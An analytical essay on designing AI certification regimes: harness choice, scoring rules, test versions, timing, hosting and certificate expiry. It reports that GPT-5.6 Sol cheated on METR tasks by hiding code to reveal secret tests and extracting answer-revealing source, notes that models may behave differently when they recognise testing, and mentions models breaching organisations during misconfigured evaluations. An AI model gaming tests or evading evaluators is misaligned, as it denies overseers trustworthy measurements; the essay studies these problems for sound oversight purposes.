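The main difference between the harnesses is memory. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long, which OpenAI calls compaction. Runs on the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness.

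ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes scores comparable. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. It is cautious about more elaborate harnesses because of an earlier experiment, in which it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games and tried them on the full public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses mostly measure the human ingenuity that went into them, and its original rule excluded harnesses from official scores.

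Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI made the opposite case in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and trains its models with retained reasoning.

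OpenAI gains from this argument, but the argument is specific, and the foundation's own tests of Astra later found a large gap in the same direction. The people who set the human baseline could also remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

The Provider Adapter seems the better condition for a certificate that lets a developer sell a product. The adapter adds general memory features but no strategy for puzzle games, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any developer can use those features. The Standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms. A regime could reasonably choose either, but it has to choose before anyone sees the scores.

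A certification regime also has to keep Standard harness scores separate from Provider Adapter scores. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On a like-for-like basis, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's launch post quotes the foundation's president saying that Astra surpassed the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, a figure from the Provider Adapter.

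### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June (METR, 2026). METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In some cases it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another case it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

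| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those results | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. It had few long tasks to begin with, since only five of its 228 are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

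A regime that restricted any model with a time horizon above 40 hours would not restrict GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard rule, but would under either of the other two rules.

On a competence test, the examiner should count cheating as failure, because a customer who orders working software has no use for a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. On a dangerous-capability test, the same rule can hide an ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, since it may have cheated because it couldn't do the work.

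The best remedy is to repair the faulty tasks and run them again. Until then, the gap between the estimates from the two extreme rules shows how uncertain the result is. If the threshold for restrictions lies between those estimates, evaluators should treat the result as inconclusive and test further. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgment may well be correct, but certification requires a measured result.

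### Who picks the version

Suppose the examiner in the running example has two versions of its customer-service test, each with 100 tasks. It believes they are equally hard, but one is easier. The weak system succeeds on 85% of tasks like those in the harder version and 92% of tasks like those in the easier one. The pass mark is 90% for both versions.

| Rule | Chance that the weak system passes |
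|---|---|
| The developer picks the easier version | 82% |
| A lottery picks one version | 46% |
| The system takes both and the average counts | 30% |
| The examiner picks the harder version | 10% |
| The system must pass both | 8% |

The strong system passes about 99% of the time or more under all five rules, so here it rarely fails even under the stricter ones. It would fail more often if it had to pass more versions. With ten versions as hard as the harder one, it would pass all of them only about 90% of the time.

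Letting the examiner pick works only if the examiner knows which version is harder and wants to use it, and an examiner that depends on the developer for its fee may not want to. A lottery prevents either of them from choosing, but a weak system still has a good chance of drawing the easy version, so a lottery suits versions that really are equivalent. Averaging several versions is usually better when the requirement concerns overall performance and the examiner has the resources for the extra runs. Requiring a pass on every version makes sense when each covers something the buyer cannot do without.

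A developer that is free to choose its test might still prefer a hard one. Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg (2021), in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals*, model two firms competing for one buyer. Each firm chooses how hard a test its product will take before knowing how good the product is. The buyer sees how hard each test was and whether each product passed.

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Products that pass a test with a pass mark of 0.5 have an average quality of 0.75, while those that pass at 0.8 average 0.9. Failing the harder test is also less damaging, because products that fail it average 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the easier one. The firms therefore tend to choose hard tests. Their choices are harder than is best for the buyer, which does slightly better if it rules out roughly the hardest fifth of tests.

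Banerjee and colleagues also calculate how often the buyer ends up with the worse product. If both firms take the same test, the error rate is 25% even with the best choice of test, because half the time both products pass or both fail and the buyer has to guess. The rate is 23.1% when the firms choose their own tests, and 20.8% when the buyer draws each test at random from the middle half of the difficulty range. It falls to 16.7% when the buyer gives one firm an easy test and the other a hard one.

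Telling two systems apart is a poor reason to give AI developers different examinations, because a certifier checks each system against a requirement and can read a score out of 100. The lesson about signalling is more useful. A developer gains credit for choosing a hard test only if buyers can see that it was hard. If the certificate shows only "passed", it makes sense to choose the easiest version. A regime that offers several levels of difficulty should therefore print the level on the certificate. Even then, the model may be too optimistic, because a developer that has tested its system privately knows roughly how good it is, and one with a weak system will avoid the hard test.

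### The strongest credible result

A dangerous-capability test is easier to pass when elicitation is weak, because a lower score helps the developer avoid restrictions. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but it gives an idea of the size of the effect. If a regime restricted models that scored above 70% on such a test, an examiner with only the Standard harness would clear Astra at all six levels of effort, but people who misuse a model can pick whichever harness works best.

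The examiner should try several strong versions of the test and base the decision on the highest credible result. A high score is not credible if the model found leaked answers or exploited a bug in the scoring. A score achieved with help from a skilled harness builder should still count, because an attacker can copy a good harness or hire someone to write one. *ARC-AGI-3* discounts such help because its benchmark has a different purpose, which is to measure general intelligence.

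A limit that does little harm on one kind of test can also invalidate the results of another. *ARC-AGI-3* stops a system once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline. The loss is negligible because the squared score for the level could be at most 4% by then. On a test of breaking into networks, the same limit would fail a model that can break in but needs six times as many steps as an expert.

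Spending caps raise the same difficulty. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, yet all twelve published Astra runs cost more than $17,000. A regime that tests for dangerous capabilities should base its cap on what a plausible attacker could spend, even if the examiner would prefer to spend less.

Taking the highest of many scores increases the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a harmless model has a 2% chance of exceeding the limit by luck on any one version. Its chance of exceeding the limit at least once over ten independent versions is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The risk drops to about 0.4% if the examiner repeats the high-scoring version with fresh tasks and imposes restrictions only if the model exceeds the limit again.

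Good elicitation usually needs the developer's help. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding harness, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a "railfree" version of the model. A developer that wants a low score has little reason to help effectively. The regime can check for this by requiring the developer to disclose its internal results on comparable tasks. If the developer got better results from the model than the examiner did, the examiner's version of the test was too weak. A system may also behave differently when it recognises it is being tested.

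### Making versions comparable

Boards that set exams for people face a similar problem whenever they write a new version of an exam. They often solve it by equating, which means using questions that appear in both the old and new versions to work out how much harder one is than the other.

Suppose versions A and B each contain 100 questions, 20 of which appear in both. One group of candidates takes A and averages 80% on the shared questions and 80% overall. Another group takes B and averages 85% on the shared questions and 80% overall. The second group did five points better on the shared questions, so it would probably have averaged about 85% on A. B is therefore about five points harder, even though the two groups had the same overall average, and a pass mark of 90% on A corresponds to about 85% on B.

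This adjustment goes wrong if the candidates have seen the shared questions before. Suppose the group that took B consisted of AI systems whose training data included those questions, and that its five-point lead came from memory. Then B is no harder than A, and the adjustment only lowers the pass mark. A system with a true success rate of 85% would pass B about 57% of the time instead of 10%. Cruz and Aji cite evidence of this danger from a study in which researchers wrote new problems to match an existing set of school mathematics questions. For some families of models, accuracy dropped by up to 13% on the new problems.

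Equating also assumes that questions which are hard for one candidate are hard for most others. AI systems often break this assumption. Without a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on both of the games described earlier, so they looked equally hard. With a harness, it scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on the other. Shared tasks can't link two versions of a test if the harness changes which tasks are hard.

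Even a benchmark's developers can have trouble judging its difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its public games as materially easier than its private ones, whereas ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the "semi-private" set used for official scores. For ARC-AGI-3 submissions, the policy accepts a gap of up to 15 points between the public and semi-private scores as good agreement. That is larger than the 10-point gap between the weak and strong systems in the running example.

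Unlike a person, a stored copy of a model can take two versions of a test without remembering the first. A regime could therefore keep a group of older models and run all of them on each new version. If their average score fell by five points, the examiner would have direct evidence that the new version was harder. This works best when the group resembles the applicants, so the examiner should keep adding recent models.

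Without such a check, changes between releases make scores hard to compare. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was a standard benchmark for a time. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the problems and its later models on all 500, while OpenAI used 477. Anthropic also averaged scores over 25 trials for one release and over five for the next.

Scoring rules change too. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median player (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 14, a system that also needed 14 would have scored 51% on that level before the change and 100% after it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reasonably argues that one unusually efficient run should not set the standard for everyone. Still, if a certificate didn't name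 the scoring rule, readers would not know which baseline the score was based on.

Published figures can also change. TNW reports that Fortune found five altered results in OpenAI's launch post for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, for example, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure used a level of reasoning that OpenAI does not sell. A certifier should lock the version before the test and publish any later correction next to the original result.

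### A sealed examination for everyone

Cruz and Aji propose to remove most of these choices. Their "LLM Olympiad", published in March 2026, borrows from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants know the rules but not the problems. Organisers would invite researchers to submit difficult tasks, select a varied set and keep even the types of task secret. Developers would commit to a frozen submission before the tasks were revealed. The organisers would run every entry through the same harness, then release the tasks, scoring code and harness for others to check.

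The rules would be public from the start and would set the format of answers, the limits on time and tools, the number of retries and the method of combining scores. Before testing began, the organisers would publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed tasks so outsiders could later confirm that nobody had altered them. If anyone found a scoring bug, the organisers would have to disclose it, fix it and rerun every submission. Models with and without tools would compete on separate tracks.

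The plan needs trustworthy organisers, as well as experts who will write good problems, keep them secret and stay out of the competition. Because the organisers publish the tasks afterwards, each event needs a new set. A small set may also favour the abilities the committee happened to include. If a developer provides only online access to its model, the organisers can't tell whether it has changed the underlying system, so Cruz and Aji would report those results as a lower grade of evidence. They have not yet run an Olympiad, and they regard it as a complement to existing benchmarks.

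The proposal would need some changes for certification. Surprise task types are good for comparing general-purpose models, but an insurer buying a claims-handling system wants a test of claims handling. The organisers should announce the type of work and keep only the particular tasks secret. Relying on one harness would also revive the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, because the same conditions might suit some models better than others. The organisers could let each developer register one general-purpose harness in advance and report its score next to the standard one, provided they state in the rules which score decides the certificate.

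The Olympiad is less suitable for testing dangerous capabilities. A single run under standard conditions is likely to miss abilities that a determined attacker would bring out, and publishing the tasks may be hazardous. Cruz and Aji suggest delayed or partly redacted release for security-sensitive tasks, which reduces that hazard but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

### How much to announce, and in what order to test

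Secrecy has a drawback even on a competence test, because developers may not prepare for something they are unlikely to face. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares the problem to deterring drivers from speeding, and argues that when preparation is expensive, the examiner should announce exactly what the test requires.

Suppose a certificate covers ten kinds of customer request, but the examiner can test only one. A developer loses $10 million if its system fails the test, and the system fails on any kind of request the developer did not prepare it for. If the examiner picks the kind secretly and at random, preparing for any one kind is worth $1 million on average. If preparation costs $2 million per kind, the developer will prepare for none. Announcing the kind in advance would at least get the developer to prepare for that one. But if preparation costs only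 $500,000 per kind, secrecy works better, because the developer will prepare for all ten.

Large AI developers can often improve many skills through the same training, which is a reason to publish the list of topics but keep secret which ones will be tested. Announcing more detail in advance makes sense for specialised requirements that are expensive to meet, such as safe drug dosing. The examiner should also consider testing all ten kinds. Automated grading makes this much cheaper for many AI tasks than for human examinations, and the developer then has a reason to prepare for everything even if it knows the list. On a dangerous-capability test, advance detail mainly helps a developer decide which abilities to hide, so the examiner has little reason to give it.

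When a system has to pass several tests, their order can matter too. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) describe a bank that faces a liquidity test and then a leverage test. The bank can buy liquid assets for the first test and get rid of them before the second. An AI developer could do much the same by tuning its system to answer quickly for a speed test and then to reason carefully for an accuracy test. There might be no single version of the system that could pass both.

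The best arrangement in Qiu and Shan's model depends on whether applicants fake their qualities or really improve them. The regulator aims to admit as many qualified applicants as possible without ever admitting an unqualified one. If applicants improve, the regulator should set the tests at the true requirement and give both at the same time, so that anyone who passes both is qualified. Under some conditions, giving them one after the other in a random order works equally well.

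If applicants respond to the tests only by faking, the regulator should make the tests stricter than the true requirement and give them in a fixed, known order. The strict tests are meant to keep out cheats, even though the fixed order seems to help them. Some qualified applicants will fall short of the stricter standard and may have to exaggerate a little to pass, and a predictable order makes this easier for them.

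This is hard to apply directly to AI because the same preparation can teach both the skill and the test. Training on thousands of refund requests may teach a system to handle refunds, or only to recognise patterns specific to one test. Fresh tasks help separate the two because memorised answers are of little use on them. Freezing the submission also prevents the developer from retuning the system between tests, so the examiner can run them in any order and still know that the same system passed them all.

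## Deciding when and on whose computers the test is run

An examiner can test a system early in development or shortly before launch. An early test leaves the developer time to fix problems, but the system may change a great deal before release. A late test describes the released system more accurately, but by then the system may have caused some of the harm the regime exists to prevent.

### Four dates for a first examination

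A developer trains a model over weeks or months and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Before releasing the model to the public, the developer usually lets its own staff, and sometimes selected partners, use it. The first examination can come at any of these stages.

| First examination | What the developer can still change | Harm that may already have occurred | How far the tested checkpoint may differ from the released system |
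|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Almost everything, including whether to continue | Theft of a checkpoint; accidents in training | A lot, since more training and most safeguards are still to come |
| Before internal use | Training, safeguards, which staff get access | The same | Considerably |
| Before public release | Safeguards, access rules, launch date; retraining is expensive | Also misuse by staff or partners; accidents in internal work | Little, if the developer freezes the submission |
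| After release | Filters and access for a hosted model; almost nothing for published weights | Any harm to customers and outsiders | Not at all, until the first update |

Testing a system just before release is usually early enough for a competence certificate. For example, a customer-service system that misreads refund rules does little damage until customers rely on it.

A dangerous model can do damage while it is still inside the company that developed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it launched on 3 September. OpenAI later explained that a model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At the launch, OpenAI said that its safety measures for Astra and similar models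 include stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and a test of the model's behaviour that it must pass before staff may use it. A regime that examines models only just before launch leaves all such measures to the developer.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, suggests testing a model when it overtakes the previous state of the art on general benchmarks, even if it is still in training. That is a sensible trigger, but the developer decides when to run those benchmarks. A regime could instead require a short test each time the computation used in training doubles. Half of the training would still take place between the last two tests, and the model may acquire a dangerous ability during that time.

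Tests of early checkpoints are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a checkpoint can break into a network, the finished model probably can too, so the developer should tighten security at once. But the finished model may still succeed where the checkpoint failed. A certification regime for dangerous capabilities needs at least two tests, one before internal use and one of the frozen system before release.

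Examinations after release are still useful because many outsiders will try things that a few examiners did not think of, but the remedies available by then are crude. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) describes a US export-control directive of 12 June 2026 that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. The government issued it after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials. Customers who relied on the model lost access to it. The government eventually lifted the restrictions but did not explain what had changed.

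The designer also has to decide whether a system must pass the version of the test in force when it is tested or the one in force when it is released. Suppose a harder version comes into force on 1 January. Under the first rule, developers will take the old version in December, even for systems they plan to release in June. Under the second, those systems would have to pass the harder version anyway, so developers gain nothing by rushing.

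### Freezing the submission

Before the first official run, the developer and the examiner should agree on a record of the system. They compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. The record also has to cover every setting that affects behaviour, including the reasoning effort, and the examiner keeps a copy or fingerprint of each. After release, the examiner repeats the process on the system that customers use and compares the two records.

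Current practice is looser. According to its statement of principles, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological abilities, aims for model snapshots "as close to their deployment configuration as possible". It also asks for versions without safety filters and discloses which configurations it received. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a "representative launch candidate" and a variant without safeguards. These descriptions follow the advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), to specify the configuration tested. They would not be enough for a certificate, which has to name the system on sale.

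Fingerprints have two practical limits. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the numbers in the file, and therefore the fingerprint, and may slightly change the model's behaviour. The examiner should therefore test the compressed version if customers will get that version. A matching fingerprint also proves only that the developer has the right file, and the developer may be using a different one to serve customers.

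The examiner can check for a substitution by sending requests through ordinary customer accounts. Suppose the frozen system refused 99% of a certain kind of harmful request, and the examiner sends 200 new ones to the released system. If the examiner investigates whenever more than five get through, an unchanged system will trigger an investigation about 1.6% of the time, while a system that now refuses only 95% will trigger one about 94% of the time. This test can detect changes in common behaviour, but it will almost certainly miss a change that affects one request in 10,000, so where the stakes are high the examiner also needs access to the servers.

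Written records can change too. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, on 3 September. Six days later, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training and expanded its account of their limitations. It listed these edits in a change log. A certification register should also log its edits and keep the original entry.

### What a launch date does to the test

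Outside evaluators often have only days to test a frontier model. SecureBio had access to the GPT-5.5 checkpoints from 2 to 9 April 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, for Astra, SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days, narrowed its assessment and then received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

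The AI Security Institute's three levels of testing show what fits into such periods. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. The standard level adds manual work to draw out abilities and takes another one to two weeks. The most thorough level can take several more weeks. The institute uses the light tests to decide whether to go further, so an examiner with a four-day window may get a worrying result and have no time to follow it up.

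Short windows do less damage to competence tests than to dangerous-capability tests. In a competence test, the examiner can run all 400 customer-service tasks at the same time, and the developer will already have worked out how to get the best performance from its system. In a dangerous-capability test, the examiner has to work that out itself. Suppose a model can break into a network with the right harness, and the examiner has a 10% chance of finding that harness each business day. The examiner then has a 34% chance of finding it within four days and an 88% chance within 20.

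If the launch date is fixed, every earlier delay shortens the time left for testing. If the regime allows 20 business days for testing before launch but the developer delivers the model ten days late, the examiner's chance of finding the harness falls to 65%. The examiner can ask to postpone the launch, but the developer may have booked computing capacity and promised the model to customers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

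A better rule starts the testing period when the examiner has a complete, working submission. Late delivery then delays the launch rather than shortening the test. The certificate should also list any planned tests that the examiner dropped, and the examiner should refuse to issue it if an essential test is missing.

The rules must also say what happens if the review isn't finished by the deadline. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

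That default prevents an examiner from holding back a model indefinitely without consequence to itself. Sexton notes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. But the default also rewards a developer for answering questions slowly, so the clock should stop whenever the examiner is waiting for the developer. If the examiner still misses the deadline, the regime could permit release to a small group of trusted users, such as defenders of critical infrastructure, while testing continues.

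### Announced dates, short notice and the examiner's discretion

Developers have a good case for predictable deadlines. A company that knows an examination will take 30 days can plan around it, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider doing so. Unexpected delays hurt small companies most. A start-up that spends $3 million a week and has one product to sell loses $30 million if an unscheduled examination delays it by ten weeks.

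Predictability also limits favouritism. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable 5's but that the government responded to it very differently. Whether or not that comparison is fair, an examiner who may test anyone at any time can also choose not to test the developers it favours.

An announced inspection is a poor way to check how a company normally behaves. Suppose a developer is supposed to monitor all internal use of a powerful model, but it switches the monitoring off on 20% of days to save money. If it knows when the inspector is coming, it will keep the monitoring on that day. Four unannounced visits on random days would have a 59% chance of catching at least one lapse.

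The regime can use both announced and short-notice testing because they serve different purposes. The examination before release should have an announced length and published entry conditions, while checks on internal practices and on the system in use can come at short notice. The examiner also needs some discretion to add tests in response to new information, such as a credible report that a safeguard has failed. Published triggers and a written reason for each extra test would make that discretion harder to abuse. The examiner can do all of this without revealing the tasks.

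### Timing rules in Europe and the United States

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most of its time limits are for reporting incidents and keeping documents. Signatories prepare a safety report for each of their most advanced models, covering risks, safeguards and external evaluations. They must report serious incidents quickly, for example within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, and keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Those records could help an examiner compare a released system with an earlier one long after launch. But the Code asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice, which leaves room for disputes.

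The United States has concentrated on access before release. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. He had rejected a more extensive draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the voluntary framework a workable starting point but acknowledges that some may disagree with the length of the review.

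The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework and made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models it covers. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The period ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly creates no power to require licences or advance approval.

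The White House finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for its release. It was still secret on 6 October, when Democrats pressed the White House about it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". But neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

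Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts that the government should hide details that would help attackers. He objects to hiding the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one, because outsiders then cannot tell whether a model passed on its merits or through political connections. Secrecy also makes planning harder for developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the tests that determine coverage are classified, so a company has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

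One argument for keeping the exact threshold secret is that a developer that knew it could tune a model to score just below it. But this doesn't justify secrecy about the length of the window, the kinds of ability tested or what happens after a high score. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest a workable division into unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of capabilities.

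A 30-day window also requires an examiner with enough staff to use it. The federal testing centre, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

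Suppose such a centre can examine two models at a time for 30 days each. If five developers submit models in the same week, the fifth waits 60 days before its test begins. A law that required the centre to finish within 30 days of submission would shorten that wait only by making each examination less thorough.

By December, the government was setting dates for outside auditing but not the length of tests. Members of its AI task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord, which agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired under these terms could still have only four days to test a model.

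### Whose computers run the test

The choice of whose computers run the test affects whether the examiner gets the access it needs to the model, whether the developer can protect its weights, and whether people outside are protected from both the model and the test.

| Host | Access for the examiner | Secrecy | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's computers | Whatever the developer permits; it can slow or withdraw access | Weights stay put, but the developer can see the tasks | Depends on the developer's security |
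| Examiner's computers | Broad; the examiner can repeat runs and check the weights directly | Tasks stay secret, but another organisation holds the weights | Depends on the examiner's security |
| Neutral site | Fixed in advance by the regime | Neither side need see the other's secrets, but the site holds both | One specialised team can maintain it for everyone |

Testing on the developer's computers is the easiest arrangement, but it leaves the developer in control. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies currently grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Testing this way can also make the examiner dependent on the developer for computing power. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its free use of AI companies' products is one reason for it to stay on cordial terms with them.

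Running the test on the developer's computers also makes it harder to keep the tasks secret. SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks private, withholds solutions and gives firms only overall scores on its private tests, so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks. But a developer that runs the model can record every task the examiner sends, even if the contract forbids it. The examiner should therefore treat any task used on the developer's computers as no longer secret.

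Moving the weights to the examiner solves these problems but creates another place they could be stolen from. If each organisation holding a copy has a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft rises from 1% for the developer alone to about 6% when five examiners also hold copies. The examiner also needs enough computing power to run the model, which few nonprofits can afford.

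The developer could send encrypted weights, and the examiner encrypted tasks, to a neutral site that would release only the agreed results. This would suit repeated, high-stakes tests, but it concentrates the risk. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Giving examiners employee-like access also allows close inspection without moving the weights. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026, according to NPR. However, examiners who work inside the company will find it harder to keep their tasks secret.

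Poor containment can hurt people uninvolved in the test. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that rogue AI agents had breached companies only weeks before the White House finished its framework. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic then announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. A halt may be the right response to an accident, but a developer waiting for a certificate loses its place in the schedule, and examiners lose time with a model that may already be in internal use.

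Most competence tests can be run on the developer's computers if the examiner uses fresh tasks and later checks the released system through ordinary accounts. Tests of hacking ability need a site that someone other than the developer has inspected, with no route to outside networks and a person who can stop the run at any time. The inspector should check the site with a harmless program before anyone loads a powerful model. If a breach halts the examination, the time limit should be paused and the restrictions on the model should stay in place, because otherwise a developer could get its model released by running an unsafe test.

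## Setting how long a certificate lasts and what change ends it

A certificate records that a system met a requirement on a certain date. That record stays true, but the permission that comes with the certificate has to end. A regime can end it on a fixed date, when the developer changes the system, or when new evidence casts doubt on the result.

A fixed expiry date limits how long a certificate can outlast a change that nobody reports. Even an unmodified system can fall below the requirement, because customers start asking about new products or attackers find better tools. Suppose the strong customer-service system has a 2% chance each month of falling below 90% in this way, and never recovers once it does. The chance that it no longer qualifies is then 11% after six months, 22% after a year and 62% after four years. A regulator that wants to keep this chance to at most 10% has to limit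 the certificate to five months. It can estimate the monthly rate by retesting a sample of certified systems.

New evidence, such as a way around the safeguards, a serious accident, or proof that the test tasks leaked, does not always justify withdrawing the certificate. A leak shows only that the score is unreliable, so the examiner should promptly retest the system with fresh tasks. Access in the meantime should depend on the possible harm. Customers can usually keep using a refund assistant while the examiner checks it. But if a credible report suggests that a cleared model can break into networks after all, the regime should restrict access before retesting the model.

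### Which changes need a new test

A regime can sort changes to a certified system into three groups. Some require a full test, others a partial test of the tasks they could affect, and the rest only a notice to the examiner before release. Requiring a full test after every change would be safest, but it is hard to do because developers adjust their systems constantly.

Whether a change ends a certificate depends on the kind of test. A larger computing budget usually helps a customer-service system, so a competence certificate can stay valid as long as notice of the change is given. On a dangerous-capability test, the same increase may bring out an ability that the examiner missed.

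| Change | Competence certificate | Clearance on a dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|---|
| New weights after further training | Full test | Full test |
| New tool | Partial test of tasks that use it | Full test if the tool lets the model act on other computers; otherwise partial |
| Weaker safeguards | Notice | Partial test of the safeguards |
| Stricter safeguards | Partial test, since the system may now refuse ordinary requests | Notice |
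| Larger computing budget | Notice | Full test |
| Smaller computing budget | Partial test | Notice |
| New group of users | Partial test on requests from that group | Partial test of the safeguards against what those users might try |

New weights require a full test in both columns because nobody can reliably predict which abilities a model will gain or lose in further training. Weakening the safeguards requires only a partial test, even for a dangerous model, because the examiner already measured the underlying ability with the safeguards off.

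A developer saves time and money by describing a change as small, so it should report every change and let the examiner decide which group it belongs in. The examiner can catch unreported changes to the weights by comparing their digital fingerprints.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

Suppose a regime requires a full test whenever an update lowers the success rate by more than two percentage points. A developer wants to replace its 95% system with a cheaper one that succeeds on 87.5% of tasks. Doing this in one step would trigger a test, so the developer makes the switch in five updates that each lower the success rate by 1.5 points. None of them triggers a test, and customers end up with a system that falls short of the certification requirement.

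A cumulative-change rule prevents this by comparing each version with the last one that passed a full test. The first update is 1.5 points below that version and doesn't need a test, but the second is 3 points below and does.

The rule also makes the decline easier to measure. If the examiner runs 400 tasks on each version, luck typically shifts the difference between two scores by about 1.5 points, so a single step is hard to tell from noise. The whole drop of 7.5 points is several times that.

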